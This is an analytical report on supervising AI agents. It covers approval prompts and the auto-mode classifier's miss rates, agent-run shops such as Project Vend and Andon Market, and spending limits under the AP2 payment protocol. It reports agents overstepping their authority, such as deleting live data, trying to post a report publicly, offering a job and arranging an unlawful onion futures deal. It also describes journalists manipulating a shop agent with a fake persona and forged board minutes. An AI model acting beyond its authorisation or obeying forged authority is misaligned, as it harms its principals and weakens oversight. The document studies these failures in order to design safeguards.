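Its other evidence is weaker than the experiment. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't show that they reviewed carelessly, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if one command in a hundred were harmful. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model rather than a person graded the harm.

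### Missed actions and wrong blocks

Anthropic's engineering report *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives rates for both kinds of error. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

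The classifier has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first has flagged. The second stage reduced wrong blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases from 6.6% to 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The distinction between confidence and permission therefore applies to the check itself too.

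The March report calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for users who carefully approve each action by hand. The August post claims only that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user who clicks through prompts. The two statements are compatible, so a company needs to know how carefully its employees review actions to judge whether auto mode could be a regression for them.

Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target or the acceptable risk vague, and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because its classifier does not judge edits inside the project, which made up more than a third of all the actions. Among the 160 actions it did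 judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

Ji and colleagues think their result is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because they made their requests ambiguous on purpose. Anthropic has also changed the classifier's model and rules since then. But short, vague requests are common, and the test suggests that auto mode is much less reliable when the user's meaning is unclear.

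Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran auto mode in October on 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could lead an agent into harm, such as leaking a password. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval, a modest improvement. They used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so they tested Anthropic's design but not the product customers use. They were also comparing auto mode with their own system.

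Anthropic also commissioned two outside tests. Apollo Research, a safety company, wrote synthetic attacks, and the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack an agent. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

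Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests do not make people safe. However, he points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. This approach has the advantage of not depending on how many dangerous commands a person or an automatic check catches.

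### What a review is worth

If 1% of actions are wrong and each wrong one costs $5,000, the expected loss is $50 per action. A human reviewer who catches 13.6% of the mistakes saves about $6.80 per action, and one who catches 5% late in a long session saves $2.50. An automatic check that catches 89% saves about $44.50.

Approving by hand is worthwhile in this example, since even $2.50 is more than a five-second glance costs. But far fewer than 1% of shell commands are likely to do $5,000 of damage. If the share is one in 10,000, a person's review saves about 7 cents per command and auto mode saves about 44 cents. At $60 an hour, five seconds of a programmer's time costs 8 cents, which is more than the person's review saves.

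Wrong blocks add to the cost of the automatic check. If each one wastes a minute, valued at $1, the 0.4% rate in Anthropic's March report adds 0.4 cents per command. The 31.9% rate that Ji and colleagues found on vague requests adds about 32 cents, which would use up most of the 44 cents.

The 13.6% may be far too low for other kinds of review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

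Participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers in several ways. The prompts described each action in plain language, and all the decisions took under two and a half minutes in total. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants were often reminded to stay alert. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome.

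For a second group, a model approved routine actions and sent the rest to the participant. It referred all seven excessive actions, but participants approved 46% of them. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that those rules sent to them.

A principal therefore can't assume that either 13.6% or 59.6% is the catch rate for a purchasing manager checking orders, or for a radiologist with years of training in reading scans. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that evaluations of human oversight should measure what reviewers detect, rather than whether an approval button exists. A company can do this, as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally inserting a harmless test case that a good reviewer should refuse.

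### A few plans or many steps

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four ways developers oversee agents: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Approving single commands is a form of watching. Claude Code also supports joint planning through its plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and proposes changes before it edits any source code. The user can approve the plan, edit it or send it back.

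Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. They evidently read plans more critically, but they may still miss a dangerous one. Users reject a plan by telling the agent what to change, and many of these changes are probably matters of taste. Anthropic reports no experiment that inserted a harmful step into a plan.

Reviewing plans still makes better use of a person's time than approving each command. Approving 100 commands in a session, at five seconds each, takes more than eight minutes. In that time, a person could carefully read one plan, which also shows what the commands are for.

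Plans also reveal the problems that developers most often step in to correct. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents about why they intervened. 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. A reader can often spot a wrong approach in a plan before the agent has written any code.

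However, a person who reviews a plan beforehand can't check the steps an agent improvises later when something goes wrong. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people have to supervise agents as they work, because testing and reviewing outputs have limits. The steps do need checking, but Anthropic's testers were supervising during the work and approved 86% of the dangerous commands. For routine steps, it is probably better for a person to review the plan and an automatic check to review each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds that approving every action is becoming hard to sustain, and cites Microsoft's argument that only high-impact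 or uncertain actions should go to a person.

Some users already limit what auto mode can approve. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on live systems. A manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

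### What the reviewer has to see

Developers who review code carefully don't always review an agent's actions carefully. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, yet 61% of them often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of neither. These figures are self-reported. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions without looking closely, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

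Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines a change adds and removes, less often approved destructive commands and requests to read passwords. A diff gives the reviewer something specific to object to, which a command often does not.

Programmers use the command "make clean && make" to delete temporary files and rebuild a program, but what it deletes depends on a file in the project. In one project it removes only the temporary files, while in another an error in that file could make it remove the source code too. The command is the same in both, so a reviewer who sees only the command has to approve both or refuse both.

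Wu, Chen and colleagues tested this with 102 harmful tasks, each paired with a harmless task that had the same request and command. Their system first ran the command in an isolated copy of the project, then showed a model what had changed. If the model refused, the system restored the earlier state.

| What the reviewing model saw | Harmful tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|
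| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the effects observed in the trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without seeing the commands' effects, the model could avoid harm only by also refusing most of the harmless commands. A person that strict would soon turn the prompts off. The reviewer in this test was a model, so the percentages don't apply directly to people, but a person who reads only the command doesn't see its effects either.

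The reviewer also needs a short account of each command. The full technical record of a command typically ran to about 62 kilobytes, while the report that the model read was under one kilobyte. The trial run added about half a second to each command that the model allowed. This short delay is worthwhile because the user can then see "this will delete 40 source files" in the prompt and not just the name of the script.

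A trial run works only when software can undo its effects, so it can't be used for sending an email or paying a supplier. For actions like these, the approval prompt has to show the whole message and its recipients, or the amount and the payee, and the agent has to wait for the answer.

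## An agent running a shop on a budget: Project Vend and its successors

A software agent can try out a shell command and undo it, but a shop is left owning whatever its agent has paid for. Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses, have let agents buy and sell with real money. In Project Vend, the first of these tests, an agent decided what to stock, which supplier to use, how much to charge and who got a discount. A spending cap would have prevented few of the agent's mistakes.

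### The first shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that ran for about a month in 2025 in the company's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Its instructions were to make a profit by stocking popular products, without ordering far more than the storage could hold, about 30 of each product. Its prompt also included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also emailed wholesalers, but was not told that Andon Labs was playing their part and supplying the goods.

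Anthropic's chart shows that the shop lost money, though Anthropic didn't publish the opening balance or the total loss. The steepest loss came when the agent bought a large number of metal cubes and then offered them for less than it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others had then made similar requests.

The agent was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It was much worse at recognising a good deal. A customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, and the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind, although six cans cost $15 online. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free. It also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. When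 an employee pointed this out, the agent announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

### Selling below cost

A spending cap limits what an agent pays for stock but not what it charges. Suppose an agent may spend $500 and buys ten cubes at $50 each. If it sells them for $40 each, it loses $100, and if it gives them away, it loses the whole $500. The cap limits the loss to $500, but if it resets every week, the agent can lose another $500 the next week.

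A minimum price is more effective. Software with a record of what each item cost can reject any sale below that figure. The check has to apply to the final price, because Claudius often quoted one price and then let the customer reduce it with a discount code. Shops sometimes sell below cost for good reasons, such as clearing food that is about to expire, so a person needs to be able to make exceptions.

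An agent can also sell things it doesn't have. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Their sales totalled more than $14,000, but none made a meaningful profit. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, including $50 of store credit. A customer asked to buy 1,000 of these credits, worth $50,000, for $1,000. The agent agreed, and then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

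When someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent estimated that filling its orders would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40. It asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. Its account held about $1,000, so a spending cap would have stopped it from buying a truck but not from promising one. A court might not enforce such an absurd promise, because the passenger who won against Air Canada over its chatbot's advice had to show that relying on it was reasonable. A customer who bought $60 of store credit for $50 would have a much stronger case. Store credit is a debt, so a cap that ignores it undercounts the agent's spending.

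### What improved the second shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December report on the second phase, describes a business that was doing better, with few weeks ending in a loss. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and the business had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools over the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts, which would have helped even an agent that had not been improved.

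Anthropic counts the introduction of procedures among the most effective changes. In the first phase, the agent had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Under its new instructions, it had to check both with its research tools before replying. This led to higher prices and longer waits, but the agent could now deliver what it promised.

Better information made that procedure possible. The agent could always see what it had paid for each item and could compare suppliers in a web browser. It could also send payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering something unusual, so the shop would lose nothing if, for example, a customer backed out of buying a $60 cube. Anthropic still did not give the agent a payment interface, so it had to go through a person for every purchase.

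Supervision by another model helped much less. Anthropic added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour Cash approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the item. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite its chief executive.

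The supervisor, Seymour Cash, ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, the agent it supervised, so it was also too eager to please. It was careless with figures too, and in one message it reported sales of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, about $64 too low. The automatic check in Claude Code is also a second model, but its job is much narrower because it compares single actions with a list of things to block. Seymour Cash had to decide whether generosity to a particular customer was good for business, and it had no better basis for that decision than Claudius did.

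Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and telling it to consider whether its plan was feasible, could counteract a stream of exploitative requests. Such reminders sometimes worked better than a supervisor, but they depend on a person noticing the problem in time.

### Onions and other unlawful deals

An engineer at Anthropic asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash proposed 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260 in total. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the shop would pay the difference if the price had risen, or receive it if the price had fallen. Neither agent flagged a problem before another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Seymour Cash then cancelled the plan.

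The deal was a problem because it was illegal, not because of its cost, so a spending cap would probably have allowed it. The shop would have paid nothing on signing, and would have owed only $60 if onions had reached 80 cents, the top of the range Seymour Cash had found.

Claudius made a similar mistake when an employee reported thefts from the fridge. It offered the employee a job as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the wage of $10 an hour was below California's minimum. At 20 hours a week, the job would have cost $200 a week, which the shop could easily have afforded because it took $409 on a good day.

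A lawyer can't review every stock order and doesn't need to. Almost all of a small shop's deals are to buy stock or sell it at the listed price, so the owner could require a person's approval for any other kind of agreement, including those about loans, jobs or future prices. Software can enforce this rule for deals that go through a checkout page, but it can't reliably detect deals the agent makes in chat messages. For those, the rule would only be an instruction to the agent.

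### Forged authority in the newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try the shop for three weeks. Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, begins with the older version of the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per purchase on its own.

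The agent was strict about its rules until nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. One of them persuaded it, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a day of free goods. Another accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it set every price to zero. It also approved buying a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

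The PlayStation 5 is the clearest case of overspending in Project Vend. It costs several hundred dollars, so an enforced limit of $80 per purchase should have stopped it. Either a person approved the purchase or the limit did not hold, and neither account explains which. Even an enforced limit would have allowed 12 purchases of $80, using up $960 of the $1,000. It also would not have stopped the agent from giving goods away, since setting a price to zero isn't a purchase.

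The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and had Seymour Cash as its supervisor. At first it refused price cuts and special requests. Then the journalist who had invented the Soviet vending machine sent Claudius a forged PDF about the company's legal status and forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

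Like an email agent that reads a planted instruction, these agents could not reliably tell their owner's orders from a customer's claims. Something similar had happened in Anthropic's office, where an employee persuaded Claudius that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the new chief executive. Claudius eventually announced that an employee named Mihir had been elected to the job, and the project's staff had to restore Seymour Cash. Andon Labs reports that another agent created a board of directors by itself and appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

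Telling the agent to confirm unusual orders with the board would not have helped in the newsroom. The forged minutes named people in the Slack channel as board members, so the agent would have been asking the journalists whether their own documents were genuine. The owner has to decide in advance who may change the rules, and software has to check which account a request comes from. If a forgery came from a customer's account, it would then not matter how convincing it was. An attacker could still take over an authorised account, but that is much harder than forging a PDF.

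The newsroom was an unusually hostile setting because the journalists were trying to break the system. Anthropic said that the model had fewer safeguards than the one it offers to customers. Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the agent's context window had filled up, which could have made it lose track of its goals. But a fraudster who sends a forged document to a company's purchasing agent can gain much more than the snacks the journalists were after.

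### Bad purchases within the budget

Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco run by an agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card. According to SFist (2026), Luna's only conditions were to spend less than the $100,000 and make a profit.

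Within two weeks, Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) described the first well-known mistake. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) adds that Luna ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop. The candles and the seat covers cost far less than the $100,000 limit.

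A Google Gemini-based agent at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm bought supplies in much the same way. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the agent ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, the agent bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. By mid-May the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, though part of the spending was for setting up.

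The canned tomatoes were a worse purchase than the gloves. If the staff use 30 gloves a day, 3,000 will last 100 days, so the order ties up some money but wastes little. The tomatoes are a complete loss because no dish on the menu uses them. A cap low enough to block either order would probably also block a normal delivery of coffee.

Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs says the agent repeated orders because records of earlier purchases dropped out of its context window. Luna seems to have a similar problem with its own rules. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after it was reminded of a policy it had written. For purchases, the remedy is fairly simple. The ordering tool can show how much of a product is in stock and when the agent last bought it, and can hold any order that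 exceeds, say, a month's use. A new product has no history, so an employee should confirm that the business can use it, as the baristas could have done because they knew they had no stove.

Andon Market's losses are harder to interpret. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found in September that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000. Five months' rent is $37,500, which could account for most of the fall if it comes out of the same money. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that Luna had estimated the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. If that means sales, the estimate seems optimistic, because rent is about $250 a day and one employee at $23 an hour costs $184 for eight hours, which leaves $66 for goods and running the model. The founders told reporters that they did not expect the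 shop to be lucrative and wanted to find out what the agent couldn't do.

It is also unclear how much the agent decides. The agent writes in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business* that it makes most decisions without human input, including orders of tinned seafood and greeting cards, and that it asks its "Board" when a tool breaks or when it is uncertain about strategy. But the SFGate reporter wrote that people have to approve every decision, and a shop assistant told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store himself. If the agent's description is right, it escalates only the decisions it finds difficult, and it apparently did not consider a large order of candles to be one of them.

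In September 2026 Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, the platform behind these businesses, so that other companies can hand their operations to agents with access to email, phone and banking. A $40,000 loss would presumably matter more to those companies than it does to a research company.

### Agents that bargain for people

An agent can also buy what its principal wants, stay within budget and still pay too much. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents trade their belongings with one another for a week. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The agents then advertised, haggled and agreed 186 deals without consulting anyone. The deals were worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the actual goods.

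That was one of four markets that ran at the same time with the same people. The other three were simulations. In two of the four, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person's agent used either Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, chosen at random. The participants did not know about this difference.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus and not Haiku |
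|---|---|
| Number of deals | About 2 more per person |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher, which could be chance |
| Fairness of a deal, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The average price was about $20, so a buyer with the weaker agent paid roughly 12% more. In the real market, people bought and sold an average of 2.7 items each. At that rate, the price differences would cost someone with a weaker agent about $14 over the week. One seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

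The price estimates are based on items that sold more than once, and the agents chose which deals to make. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus may have found keener buyers as well as bargaining better with the same ones. Its users did better either way. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Zhu, Sun and colleagues that reached similar conclusions about larger models in negotiations.

The evidence that people did not notice is a little weaker. After the trading, participants saw their results from all four markets and ranked them. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus result and 11 their Haiku result. With so few people, that split is consistent with either no preference or a moderate preference for Opus. The fairness ratings are more convincing, since they were almost identical. Each market also produced a different set of trades, so participants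 could not easily compare prices item by item.

Telling agents to bargain hard made no measurable difference in Project Deal. People who did so did not pay less, and their items were no more likely to sell. They received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that was because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. A person with a weaker agent could not make up for it by asking the agent to try harder. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that prompting does affect how well agents perform, so this result may not hold elsewhere.

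Ong's comparison of Codex and Claude Code showed that agents differ in which seller they choose as well as in how well they bargain. A company could check whether its purchasing agent favours one supplier by sending the same order to two different models, or by changing only the sellers' names. Anthropic warns that sellers may design their offers to attract agents, which would make such tests more useful.

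One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. If the agent had shown him the deal before agreeing to it, he would have spotted the mistake at once. He would have been much less likely to notice that he was paying $2.45 too much, because an approval request with only one price gives the buyer nothing to compare it with. A request that also listed two or three recent prices for similar items would help with both problems.

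## Spending caps, purchase cards and payment mandates

Employers let staff spend money without asking first long before they had AI agents. The US government's purchase cards are a well-documented example, because public rules set out what cardholders may buy and who supervises them. Payment companies are now building similar limits into systems for agents.

### How purchase cards limit a buyer

A federal employee can use a purchase card to buy supplies and services for an agency. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.201 General* (2026) makes the card the preferred way to pay for "micro-purchases", the smallest class of federal purchase, and requires agencies to authorise and train the buyers. A buyer can usually make a micro-purchase without collecting competing quotes if the price is reasonable. The main threshold rose from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).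 Construction and many services have lower limits. GSA SmartPay's *Effective October 1, 2025, FAR Amendment* (2025) says agencies can also set lower limits of their own.

The micro-purchase threshold exists because competition on a small order can cost more than it saves. SmallGovCon's *Finalized Increases to Micro-Purchase, Simplified Acquisition, and Other Thresholds* reports that federal awards at or below the old $10,000 threshold averaged more than 560,000 a year in fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Two extra hours of paperwork on each would add over 1.1 million hours a year.

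Federal rules also forbid buyers to split a large purchase merely to stay under the threshold. An office that needs 40 laptops at $1,000 each may not buy them in four orders of ten, because the threshold applies to the $40,000 total. Card programmes separate duties. The cardholder orders, an approving official reviews the purchases, and ideally a third person confirms that the goods arrived. An employee can then get away with buying a television for home only if a colleague colludes or is careless.

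| Rule | What it protects against | With an agent that places many orders a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per purchase | One large mistake, or a large order without competition | Works, but needs a limit on the total as well |
| Ban on splitting | Several small orders that avoid the limit | Needs a running total, because software can't judge motives |
| Separate approver | Private or wasteful purchases | A monthly review comes too late, so unusual orders have to wait for approval |
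| Separate receiver | Payment for goods that never arrive | Works almost unchanged for physical goods |

An agent that places ten $1,000 orders a minute spends $600,000 an hour without any order coming near $15,000. The ban on splitting is also hard to apply to an agent, because it depends on why the buyer split the purchase. An auditor can ask an employee why there were four orders, but an agent's explanation may be wrong. The agent may have split the purchase only because its ordering tool accepts one item at a time. A company can avoid judging the reason by having software add up orders by supplier and type of goods over, say, 30 days, though this will hold up some legitimate repeat orders. The total has to cover every agent in the company, since five agents with separate $15,000 limits could spend $75,000 with one supplier.

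Separation of duties is weaker if both parties run on the same model. In Project Vend, the shop agent's supervisor accepted the same forged board minutes as the agent it supervised. Combining different kinds of check is safer, with the agent choosing the goods, ordinary software comparing the order with the limits, and a person counting the boxes at the loading bay.

Purchase card rules also rely on employees who ask or refuse when their authority is unclear. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, point out that automated systems don't make this kind of judgement. They recommend that software check an agent's authority at the time of each action and refuse the action if it can't complete the check. Even with this check, an order can go through just as the agent's owner withdraws permission.

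### What the user signs

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies several of these limits to online purchases. According to PYMNTS's *Google Debuts Payments Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, Google announced it in September 2025 with more than 60 companies, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. AP2 is a set of rules for exchanging messages, so shops and payment companies have to build it into their own systems.

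The user authorises a purchase through two "mandates", digital records with a cryptographic signature that reveals any later change. The checkout mandate states what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. When the user is present, a purchase follows these steps, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*:

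1. The agent fills a cart, and the seller returns a signed checkout with the items and the price.
2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains a hash of the seller's checkout, which is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text.
3. A separate program shows the purchase to the user, who approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The mandates are now signed.
4. The user's wallet, or whichever company holds the payment details, checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
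5. The seller compares the checkout mandate with its own offer and takes the payment.
6. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The program in step 3 must not use a language model. This rule protects the user if the agent describes the purchase wrongly, because the user sees the seller's actual items and price before approving.

### When the user is absent

A user who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 has no checkout to approve yet, and probably won't be available to approve one when the price drops. The user therefore signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain limits and identify the agent's own digital key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it uses that key to sign "closed" mandates for that purchase. The seller and the payment companies then check the purchase against the user's limits.

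AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives an example in which the user authorises the purchase of one pair of a particular shoe, in one size, from one seller. The payment mandate allows up to $200 and expires after an hour. The agent pays $199. The wallet would have had to refuse a charge of $201, so the $200 limit is enforced.

The AP2 documentation recommends giving a mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. If the user is waiting for a price to fall, that could be weeks, and the agent could buy the item long after the user has lost interest. The documentation therefore advises developers to let users manage active mandates and to notify them of purchases.

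AP2's *Payment Mandate* also describes limits on repeated purchases, one on how often the agent may buy and another on the total it may spend. If an agent has spent $900 of a $1,000 budget, an order for $150 has to fail. Somebody has to keep the running total, which is difficult if several companies handle the payments. If a mandate allows two wallets and each counts only its own payments, the agent could spend $2,000. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, has proposed a shared record that payment companies could consult. Its draft was open for comment until 30 September 2026.

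A request that names no product is harder to turn into limits. The checkout mandate can list acceptable products, but for a request like "good running shoes", the agent will usually draw up that list. A seller unsure whether an offer meets the user's needs can require the user to come back and confirm.

### Who can prove what

The mandates and receipts can settle some disputes:

| Question | Evidence | Who may hold it |
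|---|---|---|
| Did the user authorise this purchase? | Checkout mandate | Agent and seller |
| What did the seller offer, and at what price? | The seller's signed checkout | Agent and seller |
| Did the user authorise the payment? | Payment mandate | Agent, wallet, card network and payment processor |
| Did the payment go through? | Payment receipt | The same |
| Did the mandate match what the user had asked for? | None in AP2 | Nobody |

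The seller normally holds the evidence about the goods, and the payment companies hold the evidence about the money. The shared hash shows that both sets of evidence belong to the same purchase.

The last question is the hardest because the agent writes the mandate. Suppose a user asks for shoes that can be returned, and the agent leaves that condition out of the mandate. If the user approves the mandate without noticing, the records will show a valid purchase of shoes that can't be returned. AP2 also doesn't specify who pays for a mistake or how long companies must keep the evidence.

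### Adoption and known weaknesses

AP2 has many supporters but little visible use. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment to test by August 2026 and had to build their own. PYMNTS's *Google Debuts 'Universal' Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Google's newer shopping protocol is compatible with AP2, but compatibility doesn't show that shops use the two together. Competing systems are also at an early stage. Visa announced in November that more than 140 participants had joined a programme to test payments by agents.

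Simpler limits have reached customers sooner. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) reports that Walmart lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200. Customers can instead require approval of every transaction, according to The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. The cap presumably covers only Walmart purchases, so an agent with a $200 cap at each of five shops could spend $1,000. In a survey that Digiday cites, 67% of consumers said they were unlikely to let an agent complete a purchase without a review.

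Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight as high risk. In one, an attacker plants false information in a product catalogue or another source that the agent reads before the user or agent signs. Every signature is then valid, but the purchase is not what the user wanted.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent planted instructions, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the limits to bound the loss. In the shoe example, a deceived agent could pay $200 for a pair worth $120, but it could not buy a television.

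This limit depends mainly on the agent's own software, which is supposed to wait for a rejection before it tries again. Under the same document, payment companies "MAY" reject several purchases under one mandate, but they don't have to. If the software doesn't wait, a $200 mandate that lists three sellers might pay for three pairs. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 flaws in AP2's sample code and design, including a failure to enforce limits on the payee, although AP2's specification requires that check.

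### Agents that negotiate with suppliers

Companies also use agents to negotiate with suppliers. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) mentions Pactum, whose software handles many of Walmart's smaller supplier negotiations. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version, a chatbot that traded terms such as discounts and payment periods within bounds Walmart had set. In a pilot, it reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers it approached and saved Walmart an average of 1.5%.

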